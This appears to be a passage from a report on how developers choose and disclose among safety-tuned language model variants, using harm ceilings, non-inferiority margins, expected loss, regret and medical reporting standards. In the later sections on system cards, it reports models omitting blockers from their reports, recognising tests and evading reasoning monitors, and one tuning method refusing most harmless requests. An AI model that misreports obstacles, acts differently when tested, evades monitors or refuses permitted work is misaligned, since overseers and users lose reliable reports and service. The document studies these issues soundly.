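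A 10% ceiling is also lax for a severe harm, because people can try again. If a user rewords a request five times and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 41%. Keeping that chance at 10% would require a rate of about 2% per attempt.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how established risk management sets criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks. The European Commission's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it commit to specifying when a systemic risk is acceptable and to deciding on that basis whether to proceed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety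 chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects.

None of this gives a specific number for the ceiling. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a persistent lack of agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. The European criteria also concern the risk from a whole model in the world, so a team still has to work out what harm rate on a test set corresponds to that risk. The ceiling is therefore a judgement. It is also crude, since a 10% ceiling accepts a variant at 9.9%, rejects one at 10.1%, and doesn't distinguish 9.9% from 2%. A ceiling works better for screening out variants than for ranking those that pass.

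### A margin on broad harm

A team that set out to reduce harassment may want the variant that is best on harassment, provided that nothing else gets much worse. Drug regulators have a test for "not much worse". In FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US regulator calls a new drug non-inferior if the upper 95% confidence limit on its shortfall against an established drug is below a margin fixed in advance. For two variants, the condition is

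upper 95% limit of (candidate's broad harm rate − reference's broad harm rate) < margin

The reference could be the model already in use or the variant that does best on broad harm.

Suppose the team allows the broad rate to worsen by up to 2 points. The Virtuous variant's rate is 4.0 points higher than the Consequentialist's, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 7.5 points if every answer is independent and −3.7 to 11.8 points if each prompt counts only once. Both upper limits are far above 2, so the Virtuous variant fails.

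With a margin of 8 points, the narrower interval would make the Virtuous variant non-inferior but also demonstrably worse, because the whole interval lies between zero and 8 points. The FDA lists this among the possible results of a trial. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* adds that it is unlikely except in very large studies, and gives it as a reason to choose the margin carefully. The wider interval would give an indeterminate result because it includes both zero and 8 points.

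The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) bases the margin for safety measures on an acceptable increase in risk. A developer can express that increase as a count. If 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a margin of 2 points permits 20 more harmful answers. Another method starts from how much the established drug improves on a placebo and requires the new drug to keep some fraction of that improvement. This method would allow far too much harm here. The untuned Mistral model has a harm rate of 92.7% outside harassment, and the Consequentialist variant's tuning removed about 73 points. A variant that kept half of that benefit would still have a harm rate of 56%. The guideline warns against this reasoning because a large effect does not make a large loss acceptable.

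The budget is also a poor basis for choosing the margin. *Through the looking glass*, a commentary on non-inferiority trials, reports that investigators sometimes work out the largest trial they can afford and justify the margin afterwards. EMA calls this bad practice and says they should instead admit that they cannot show non-inferiority. Testing against a narrow margin can take thousands of prompts. If two variants both have a true broad rate of 20%, showing that one is within 2 points of the other takes about 6,300 prompts per variant in an unpaired test. If both answer the same prompts and disagree on a tenth of them, about 2,000 prompts are enough.

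EMA also does not let a sponsor justify a wider margin with advantages it only expects the drug to have elsewhere. The sponsor has to demonstrate them. Similarly, a developer must show that the candidate is better on the target and within the margin on everything else. The Virtuous variant fails both tests, since the two variants are tied on harassment too.

A careless test makes it easier to show that a variant is non-inferior, but harder to show that one is better. If the prompts are so blatant that every variant refuses them, the variants look equally safe. Judge errors also shrink the measured gap. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity for both variants would measure a true gap of 2.2 points as 1.9, just inside the margin.

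A placebo group shows whether a drug trial could detect a difference, but giving patients a placebo is often unethical. A developer can include the untuned model for the same purpose at little cost and without that ethical problem. The developer should also include a variant known to be slightly worse, because a test that detects a 73-point gap may still miss a 3-point gap.

A single margin on the broad rate can miss large changes in individual categories. The 4.0-point gap in the example combines a cybercrime rate that is 13.1 points worse with a misinformation rate that is 9.6 points better. The team could set a margin for each category, but a variant that is truly no worse would then have to pass every test. If it had an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it would pass them all only 26% of the time. Setting separate limits for only the one or two most severe categories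 is more practical. The team should also compare every release with the same reference, because five releases that are each 2 points worse than the one before would add up to a 10-point decline.

This rule fits a team that has a clear target and can state how much worsening it would tolerate, but can't put a weight on every category.

### The lowest expected loss

A team that can estimate weights for everything can add up the damage and choose the variant with the least. The expected loss per request is

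L = π Σ pₖsₖhₖ + (1 − π)cf

As before, π is the prevalence of harmful requests and, for each category k, p is its share of those requests, s is the damage done by one harmful answer, and h is the harm rate. The last term covers harmless requests, where f is the benign refusal rate and c is the loss from refusing one of them.

In the simplest version, the team ignores refusals and divides harm into harassment, with weight w, and everything else. The two variants are then equal when

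1.0w + 24.0(1 − w) = 2.9w + 20.0(1 − w)

which gives w = 4.0 / 5.9, the same 68% or so above which the Virtuous variant led in the earlier comparison of weights. One fewer harmful answer from the Consequentialist variant would have raised the figure to 81%.

The full formula needs more inputs. With the invented prevalences and severities from the comparison of category weights, the Virtuous variant does 0.280 units of damage per harmful request and the Consequentialist variant does 0.264, where one unit is the damage done by one harassing answer. If 1% of requests are harmful, the Virtuous variant does 280 units of damage per 100,000 requests and the Consequentialist variant does 264.

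Those totals leave out refusals of harmless requests because the study gives no benign refusal rates for these models, and those rates could change which variant is better. If refusing 50 harmless requests is as bad as giving one harassing answer, each percentage point of benign refusal adds about 20 units. The Virtuous variant would then be the better choice if its benign refusal rate were at least 0.9 points lower than the Consequentialist variant's. A 0.9-point gap would be unremarkable, since versions of a single Qwen model in the Arabic tuning study differed by about 10 points.

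Comparing harm rates alone can lead a team to choose a model that refuses most harmless requests. *SafeEvo* (2026) compares ways of tuning Llama-3-8B, which began with a harm rate of 50.3% on HarmBench. One method, SN-Tune, reduced the harm rate to zero, but the model then refused 86.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. The paper's own method, SCA, left a harm rate of 5.7% and a benign refusal rate of 1.6%. SN-Tune also cut the model's score on school maths problems from 50.3% to 31.5%, while SCA cut it to 48.9%.

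The formula assumes that damage rises in proportion to the harm rate, but Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm people suffer. One reason is that users can try repeatedly. With five independent attempts, a user would get a harmful chemical or biological answer 95% of the time from the Virtuous variant, 85% from the Consequentialist one, and 36% from the broad Virtuous one. The gap between the first two therefore matters less than their single-attempt rates suggest.

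The sum leaves out harms that nobody has listed. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks test only predefined risks that researchers already understand. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that developers should also judge a training approach by how well it carries over to situations far from its training examples, since more of these arise the longer a model is deployed. Results on a harm category kept out of training give a rough idea of how well an approach carries over. For the harassment-tuned pair, that category was chemical and biological harm, and the Consequentialist variant did better on it.

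Minimising expected loss also treats uncertainty differently from a non-inferiority test. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of someone hurrying home who has records of two bus routes, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. The sensible choice is the faster route, even if the difference is not statistically significant. By the same logic, a team that has to release one of two tied variants today should take the one with the lower estimated loss, but it shouldn't claim that this variant is safer. The argument is weaker when one variant is already in use, because switching has drawbacks and selection may have made the challenger look better than it is. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can show whether more research is worthwhile, and for the Mistral pair it clearly is.

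### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced a medical version of this calculation in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to compare prediction models by their consequences for patients. It needs only one judgement about how bad a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary intervention. That judgement is expressed as a threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 20%, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains, a missed cancer is four times as bad.

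The net benefit of a test is

net benefit = sensitivity × π − (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × w

where π is the prevalence and w is the odds at the threshold. The unit is true cases found, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 real cases per 100 people with no false alarms.

For a language model, suppose that every harmful answer does the same damage, s. Sensitivity is then 1 − h, 1 − specificity is f, and w is c/s. Substituting these gives

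net benefit = π − [πh + (1 − π)f × c/s] = π − L/s

Since π and s are the same for every variant, the variant with the highest net benefit has the lowest expected loss. With several categories, the team replaces s with the severity-weighted sum, and ranking the variants by either measure still gives the same order.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so readers with different priorities can each see which model suits them. The table lists net benefit by threshold for the Llama-3-8B models from *SafeEvo*, assuming that 1% of requests are harmful. Net benefit is the number of harmful requests stopped per 100,000, minus a penalty for false alarms, so a model that answers everything scores zero.

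| One harmful answer is as bad as | Threshold | Starting model | SCA | SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmless refusal | 50% | −295 | −641 | −84,536 |
| 10 | 9% | 418 | 785 | −7,554 |
| 50 | 2% | 481 | 912 | −711 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 496 | 942 | 914 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 497 | 943 | 983 |

SCA is the best of the three for any ratio between about 2 and 1,500. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test when it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences, and SCA meets that standard for the range most people would consider reasonable. The upper limit is less certain because XSTest's harmless requests look risky, and SN-Tune would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary ones. If the gap in refusals of harmless requests were a tenth as large, SN-Tune would be the best choice from a ratio of about 150.

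Expected loss, in either form, fits a team with usable logs, some basis for grading severity and a measured benign refusal rate.

### When people dispute the weights

Sometimes the people responsible cannot agree on the weights, for example because one worries mainly about misinformation and another about weapons. The team can then compare variants by regret, which is how much worse a variant does under a given set of weights than the best variant under those weights. It chooses the variant whose largest regret across the proposed sets of weights is smallest.

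Under the four sets of weights used earlier to combine the categories, the largest regret is 3.5 points for the Virtuous variant (when weights follow the number of prompts) and 3.4 for the Consequentialist variant (when they follow the invented prevalences), which is too small a difference to justify a choice. If the team allows any weights at all, the largest regret occurs when all the weight is on one category, because each variant's loss is linear in the weights. The largest regret is then 13.1 points for the Virtuous variant, on cybercrime, and 9.6 points for the Consequentialist variant, on misinformation, so the Consequentialist variant is the choice under this rule.

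Among the four undominated variants, the broad Virtuous one has the lowest maximum regret, 3.8 points, which occurs in the chemical and biological harm category. The other three have maximum regrets between 6 and 12 points.

The rule has an awkward property. Adding a variant that nobody would choose can change which of the others wins, as in this invented example:

| Variant | Harm rate, first weights | Harm rate, second weights | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret with C |
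|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6% | 7% | 3 | 6 |
| C | 12% | 1% | | 6 |

Adding C to a comparison of A and B changes the choice from B to A, even though A and B themselves are unchanged. The team should therefore settle the shortlist before calculating regrets, and leave out variants that have already exceeded a ceiling.

Regret also gives an extreme view as much influence as a moderate one, because only the worst case counts. If the team can agree on how much credence each set of weights deserves, it should average the weights and minimise expected loss instead. It should use regret only when it can't agree on those credences.

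### Testing how fragile the answer is

Before acting on a result, the team changes one input at a time to see whether the winner changes. One quick check is to leave out each category in turn. In the ranking by prompt count, the Consequentialist variant keeps the lower harm rate whichever single category the team removes, although its lead shrinks to 0.9 points without cybercrime.

The break-even figures show that the result is much more sensitive to severity weights and refusals. A team in this position should probably measure refusals of harmless prompts first, since these prompts are easy to collect and judges tend to agree on what counts as a refusal.

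### Alternatives to choosing

If all the shortlisted variants are poor, that is often a reason to train another. The Mistral results favour retraining on a mix of harms, since the broad Virtuous variant dominates the harassment-tuned one. The retrained model is a new candidate, so it needs the full set of tests, including one for refusals of harmless requests.

A team can also build the limit into the training. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune a model under a constraint on the share of prompts whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.4. In tests on three models with a poison ratio of 0.5, harm stayed at the level of the safety-tuned starting model or was statistically indistinguishable from it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it well above that level. On two classification tasks, accuracy was close to that of the best methods. The method preserves existing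 safety during later training but does not create it. A single constraint on the overall share of prompts also would not stop one category from getting worse, so a team would want a separate constraint for each category that has a ceiling.

Adding a filter for the weak category is quicker. To bring the harassment-tuned Virtuous variant under the 10% ceiling, a filter would have to catch 77% of the chemical and biological requests that the variant answers harmfully. For the Consequentialist variant, it would have to catch 69%. Published catch rates may not apply, because a filter may mostly catch blatant requests that the variant already refuses. Filter performance also varies widely between test sets. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that the harmful rate with Llama Guard 4, a ready-made filter, was 6.5% on AdvBench but 53.6% on BeaverTails.

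Even a perfect filter for chemical and biological requests would leave the Virtuous variant with 171 harmful answers out of 1,200, compared with 53 for the broad variant with no filter. Filters can also change which variant is better. With perfect filters for both cybercrime and chemical and biological requests, the Virtuous variant would give 74 harmful answers and the Consequentialist one 92, which reverses their order. A team that plans to use filters should compare variants with the filters in place.

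The last option is to release different variants for different uses. The gain may be small when one variant is good at everything. If a perfect router sent each harmful request to whichever of the twelve Mistral variants did best in its category, the overall harm rate would be 3.4%, compared with 4.4% for the broad Virtuous variant alone. Some of that gain would be due to luck in picking the best variants. Separate versions make more sense when customers have different legitimate needs, as a biology laboratory and a homework app do. The developer then has to control who gets which version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that developers' safety frameworks specify what a company must do as its models become more capable, but give little guidance on who may obtain a capability. It proposes tiers of access, which could reuse the frameworks' thresholds and evaluations.

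### Objections to weighing harms

Some people will object that adding up harms is meaningless because an insult and a recipe for nerve gas have no common unit. The usual reply is that every choice, including equal weights, implies an exchange rate. But making a choice doesn't prove that the implied rate was right, or even that there was one, so the objection is valid when expected loss is presented as a measurement. It doesn't apply to dominance or ceilings, which compare each category only with itself, and those two steps are enough to reject both harassment-tuned variants.

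The complaint that severity weights are guesses is also correct. Vickers and colleagues answer a similar worry about threshold probabilities by pointing out that a doctor with no idea of the right threshold couldn't use a risk score at all, however accurate it was. As with the case mix, a team needs to know only which side of the break-even point it is on. Reasonable people could put the severity of a chemical or biological answer on either side of the break-even score of about 3.3, so the weights can't decide between the two harassment-tuned variants. But every set of weights gives the same answer when either of those variants is compared with the broad Virtuous one.

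A product built for one setting may rightly favour its target category. Del Pinal and colleagues note that a media company might care most about misinformation and a biotech company about biological weapons. The loss formula already allows for this, because each product has its own prevalences and severities. The team should estimate these from the product's logs and risks, not from the topic it tuned for. Suppose harassment makes up 80% of the harmful requests on a school messaging service, and all harms count equally. The Virtuous variant would then have a harm rate of 5.6% and the Consequentialist one 6.3%, so the service would have some reason to prefer the Virtuous variant if a larger test confirmed its lead on harassment. It would still need a ceiling on chemical and biological harm, since pupils can ask about that too. The broad Virtuous variant, by comparison, would have a harm rate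 of 1.7%.

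## Recording and publishing the choice

A team with two variants, four sets of category weights and three wordings of the judge's rubric can compare the variants in twelve ways. If the variants are equally safe and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The real chance is lower because the comparisons use the same answers, but it is still well above 5%. A reader who sees only one comparison can't allow for the others. The team can remove most of this doubt by recording its rule for choosing a variant before it has results and publishing the rule with them.

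### Fixing the rule in advance

The plan can fit on one page. It should state:

1. the main measure, with the test prompts, judge model, rubric and cut-off behind it;
2. the weight of each category and where the weights come from;
3. the margin by which other harms may worsen, and the reference variant;
4. any ceilings, and whether a variant has to pass them on its observed rate or on its upper confidence limit;
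5. the number of prompts and the smallest gap they can detect;
6. what the team will do if variants tie.

Teams are most likely to forget the tie rule, which can determine which variant they release. If they write it after testing, they are in effect choosing the variant directly. For example, the two leading harassment-tuned Mistral variants count as tied on both measures. A team would release the Virtuous variant if it broke ties by the lower target rate, but the Consequentialist variant if it used the lower broad rate.

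A plan is specific enough if two people who apply it separately to the same results pick the same variant. The team can check this with made-up results before testing begins. Ceilings are often too vague. For example, "below 10%" could refer to the observed rate or to the upper limit, and the broad Virtuous variant meets that ceiling only if it refers to the observed rate.

The plan needs to cover only the final comparison on held-out prompts. Before that comparison, the team can try any weights or judges on its development prompts. The team can deposit a copy of the plan with an outside evaluator to prove when it was written. If the plan is confidential, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text.

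### What medical reports have to include

Reports of diagnostic tests used to leave out much of what a reader needs in order to judge them, such as how the researchers recruited patients. In 2003, a group of researchers and editors published a checklist called STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, set out the current version, which has 30 items. These are the ones that matter most for choosing a variant:

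| Item | In a medical study | In a report on model safety |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Cut-offs for the test and the reference standard, and whether the researchers fixed them in advance | Filter thresholds, the judge's cut-off, weights and margins, with the date of each |
| 13b | Whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test results | Whether human labellers knew which variant wrote an answer and how the judge had scored it |
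| 15 | How the researchers handled indeterminate results | How the team counted partial, garbled and disputed answers |
| 18 | Intended sample size and the reason for it | Number of prompts, answers per prompt and the smallest detectable gap |
| 19 | A diagram of how many people entered and left the study | How many variants the team trained, tested and rejected at each step |
| 21a | Severity of disease among the sick | Shares of blatant, disguised and ambiguous harmful requests |
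| 21b | Other conditions among people without the disease | Kinds of harmless request, including those that look risky |
| 23 | Test results set against the reference standard | The judge's labels set against human labels, for each variant |
| 24 | Accuracy with confidence intervals | Harm and refusal rates, with intervals that treat each prompt as one unit |
| 28, 29 | Registration number and full protocol | Where readers can find the dated plan |

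STARD allows cut-offs chosen after the data are in, but researchers have to label them as exploratory. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a similar standard for a branch of dentistry, warns that picking the best-performing cut-off can overstate accuracy, which is another case of the winner's curse. A developer that finds a better filter threshold during final testing can publish it, but should disclose that it was chosen then and confirm its performance on new requests.

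Item 21 covers case mix. Item 21a covers the harmful requests, so a reader who knows that 90% of them are blatant can discount a low harm rate. Item 21b covers the harmless requests, whose mix matters because a model that refuses 1% of requests for soup recipes is much worse than one that refuses 1% of questions about poisons in detective stories.

Indeterminate results can reverse the order of two variants. In this invented example, each variant answered 1,000 harmful requests, and the judge could not classify some of the answers:

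| | Harmful | Unclear | Harm rate, unclear counted as safe | Unclear left out | Unclear counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 30 | 60 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Variant B | 50 | 10 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |

Variant A looks safer unless more than 40% of the unclear answers are harmful. A team that publishes only the two rates, 3.2% and 5.1%, leaves out that condition. The team should also report the number of unclear answers and have people read a sample of them.

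*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items after consultation with more than 240 people. Several apply directly to language models. Researchers have to say whether their data match the distribution of disease expected in the intended population, and how any outside test set differs from the development data. They also have to give software versions and say who labelled the data.

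Another new item is whether the researchers have stored the system's outputs so that others can audit them. Without the outputs, nobody can run a paired test later, which is the problem with the Mistral variants. A developer should at least keep every answer from the final test, even if it shows the harmful ones only to outside evaluators.

A checklist has limited effect if nobody enforces it. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items after the 2003 STARD checklist appeared. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Studies often omit the items that matter for reporting a choice of model. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that, of 114 studies in one radiology journal, fewer than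 20% explained how they had handled indeterminate results or chosen their sample size, and only one gave a registration number.

Requiring a reporting standard may work better. *Has the quality of reporting improved* compared papers in the journal *Radiology* from 2015 with papers from 2019, when the journal required STARD. The share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%, and the share that reported how patients were selected, such as consecutively, rose from 56% to 93%. The comparison covers only 66 papers, and reporting might have improved over those years anyway.

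Even a badly completed checklist is useful, because readers can see what is missing. One copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for a preprint about a diagnostic model that uses acoustic features, has blank lines for sample size, registration, protocol and stored outputs. Few readers would have noticed that all four were missing without the checklist.

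### One release, disclosed in two ways

Suppose a company has tuned its chat model against harassment. Everything in this example is invented. The company could announce the new version in one sentence:

> Our latest safety tuning has cut harmful answers about harassment by three-quarters.

Or it could publish this:

> The company compared eight variants and released variant 5. Its plan, dated before testing, gave harassment 40% of the weight because harassment makes up 40% of harmful requests in the company's logs. Variants 5 and 2 tied on the weighted harm rate, and the plan broke ties in favour of the lower harassment rate. The company changed its plan once, to replace a rubric that had labelled some refusals as harmful, and rescored every variant. On answers that people had also labelled, the judge's error rates were similar for the current model and variants 5 and 2. Ranges in the table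 are 95% confidence intervals.
>
> | | Current model | Variant 5, released | Variant 2, runner-up |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Harm rate, 1,000 harassment requests | 8.0% (6.5–9.8) | 2.0% (1.3–3.1) | 5.0% (3.8–6.5) |
> | Harm rate, 3,000 requests in five other categories | 9.0% (8.0–10.1) | 11.0% (9.9–12.2) | 9.4% (8.4–10.5) |
> | Of these, 600 cybercrime requests | 14.0% (11.5–17.0) | 22.0% (18.9–25.5) | 15.0% (12.4–18.1) |
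> | Refusals of 2,000 harmless requests | 4.0% (3.2–5.0) | 6.0% (5.0–7.1) | 4.5% (3.7–5.5) |
> | Weighted harm rate | 8.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% |

The one-sentence version is true, but a reader would take it to mean that the new model is safer, and for many users it isn't. The harm rate fell by 6 points on harassment and rose by 2 points on everything else, so the release lowers the total only where harassment makes up more than a quarter of harmful requests. For a company that builds a coding tool, where the share might be 5%, the total would rise from about 9.0% to 10.6%. That company would be better off with variant 2, at 9.2%, but it would learn that variant 2 exists only from the longer version.

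The choice still looks defensible in the longer version. At 40% harassment, the release improves on the current model, and the company followed its plan. But the longer version also shows two decisions that a critic could reasonably attack. The company used a tie rule that let it accept much worse results on cybercrime for no measurable gain overall, and it gave a harmful cybercrime answer no more weight than an insult.

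### What system cards report

The closest current equivalent to such a disclosure is the system card that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes much of the information in the template. It breaks safety results down by category, with separate tables for users under 18, for images and for agents. A chart plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. The card also gives 95% confidence intervals for the results of one set of jailbreak tests.

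On requests that combine text and images, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in one category, hate. OpenAI was right to report that the drop is not statistically significant, but readers also need the confidence interval for the difference.

The comparisons are harder to interpret because OpenAI built its main benchmarks around real conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of requests, but on unrelated ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 90%, though they are equally safe. OpenAI's benchmarks are probably less lopsided, and OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also acknowledges that its jailbreak prompts put earlier models at a disadvantage because attackers designed the prompts to defeat those models. A developer could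 avoid the problem by adding requests that it selected without looking at any model's answers.

Test settings also affect what a safety result shows. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because most usage happens there, and capability at the highest. Testing safety at the lowest setting is sensible for estimating typical harm, but it is less informative about a determined attacker, who can choose the setting.

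The card's change log is a good example of how to record departures from a plan. In the month after release, OpenAI corrected health results affected by a misconfigured test, clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added Astra's results on updated versions of some tests. It also removed a plot comparing two metrics, to reduce confusion. An archived copy of the plot would have let readers check whether removing it changed the overall impression of the results.

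In its main content-safety results, OpenAI compares Astra with earlier released models. This helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show how OpenAI chose among its own candidates. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) went somewhat further by describing unreleased snapshots that had followed harmful instructions too readily. It also gave overall rates of harmless answers and needless refusals, with margins of error. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) reported automated content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a reader could see the direction of each change but not how often the model failed. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so these examples illustrate reporting formats and don't rank the companies today.

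Published benchmarks have similar gaps. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that developers typically give single figures without confidence intervals, and that only 72 come with a statement of which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues also recommend calling a test result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, because it describes only the prompts in the test.

### A mixed result in public

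When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it published losses alongside gains. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI adds that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on "Blocker Deception".

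*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other losses listed in the highlights at the start of the card. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall and responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI could have published only the favorable workplace result, so reporting the losses as well helps readers. But none of the highlights Mowshowitz lists gives a rule for weighing the gains against the losses, so readers can't tell from them how much worse the omissions would have had to be for OpenAI to hold the models back. The change to the refusal boundaries also needs to be reported with the rate at which the models refuse benign requests.

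Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about the alignment results. He argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so unchanged scores mean alignment has worsened. This is plausible if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, but the size of the effect is unknown, and unchanged scores alone can't show whether it occurred. At a minimum, a developer should publish its measure of test recognition next to the safety scores, since a reader who sees only the scores will assume they are accurate.

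### Legal reporting duties

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, both from 2025, set out what the largest developers have to report. Companies may sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Under the code's safety chapter, a company must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risk before putting it on the market. In the report, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how it ran and scored its evaluations and compare scores across model versions. For each relevant evaluation, it supplies at least five samples of inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that it can't pick only its best answers. The company publishes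 only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary leaves out details that would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets.

SB 53 requires more public disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A system card can serve as that report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

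Both texts leave most of the disclosure template to the developer's discretion. SB 53 covers risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which excludes ordinary harassment. The EU code names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither requires a developer to publish harm rates for every category, confidence intervals, benign refusal rates or the number of candidates it rejected, so a company could comply with both and still report its harassment results in one sentence.

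Both texts also leave out any instruction to record in advance how a developer will choose among acceptable variants. The EU code's criteria for acceptable risk are set before the results, but they determine only whether a model may go on the market, and several variants could meet them.

### Objections to publishing

An attacker could use a table of harm rates by category to find where a model is weakest. For broad categories the risk is modest, because anyone with access to the model can learn the same thing by asking it a few dozen questions. More detailed results are riskier. Attackers could reuse a published list of the prompts that drew harmful responses, and a developer that has released a model's weights can't fix the weakness afterwards.

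One compromise is to publish bands instead of exact rates. With three bands (under 5%, 5–20% and over 20%), the harassment-tuned Virtuous and Consequentialist variants of Mistral fall in the same band in five of the six categories. They differ only in general harm, where the Virtuous variant looks better, although it gave more harmful answers overall. Bands this wide are useless for comparing close candidates, but they work well for large differences. The broad Virtuous variant, for example, has no category above 20% and four below 5%.

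The exact figures can go to outside evaluators. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and published its findings in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One early variant, which ran without the separate biological filters, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that task.

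The variants with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. The public now knows that a candidate had a weak layer of protection and that OpenAI changed it, without having seen the requests. The updated variant's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from the same benchmark that exposed the fault. Testing the variant on new requests of the same kind would show whether the repair works beyond the benchmark.

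The same episode illustrates a second objection, that plans fixed in advance work poorly when development is fast. SecureBio got access on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. A plan that named particular variants in October would have been out of date within two weeks.

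The plan fixes the measures, weights and limits, which can stay the same as candidates change, so it doesn't have to name variants. It can also require any repaired variant to repeat the whole final test. A team can amend the plan at any time before it opens the held-out results, as long as it dates the amendment. If a new danger appears after that, the team should act on it and report the departure from the plan. The main drawback is that each new round of candidates makes the held-out prompts less independent, so a team that releases every few weeks will have to keep writing new ones.

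The length of system cards is also a fair complaint. Few people will read a hundred pages, so a developer can disclose a bad result and still have it go mostly unnoticed. In medicine, according to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, evidence that abstracts of accuracy studies were incomplete led to a separate short standard, STARD for Abstracts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra similarly condenses the card to seven points, including that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

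A summary is also the easiest place to be selective. The plan should therefore name the figures that will appear in it: the target and broad harm rates, the worst category, the benign refusal rate and the number of variants compared. For the invented release above, these fit in two sentences:

> Variant 5, chosen from eight, gives harmful answers to 2% of harassment requests (down from 8%) and 11% of other harmful requests (up from 9%). Its rate of harmful answers is highest for cybercrime requests, at 22% (up from 14%). It refuses 6% of harmless requests (up from 4%).

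The hardest objection to answer is that a developer that publishes its losses looks worse than a rival that publishes only gains, even if its model is safer. No single company can remove that incentive to leave losses out. A shared format would help, because an empty line in a rival's table would then be as noticeable as a bad number. The record of STARD suggests that the format would have to be compulsory. Customers could make it so without waiting for a legislature, by refusing to buy a model whose developer leaves those lines blank.
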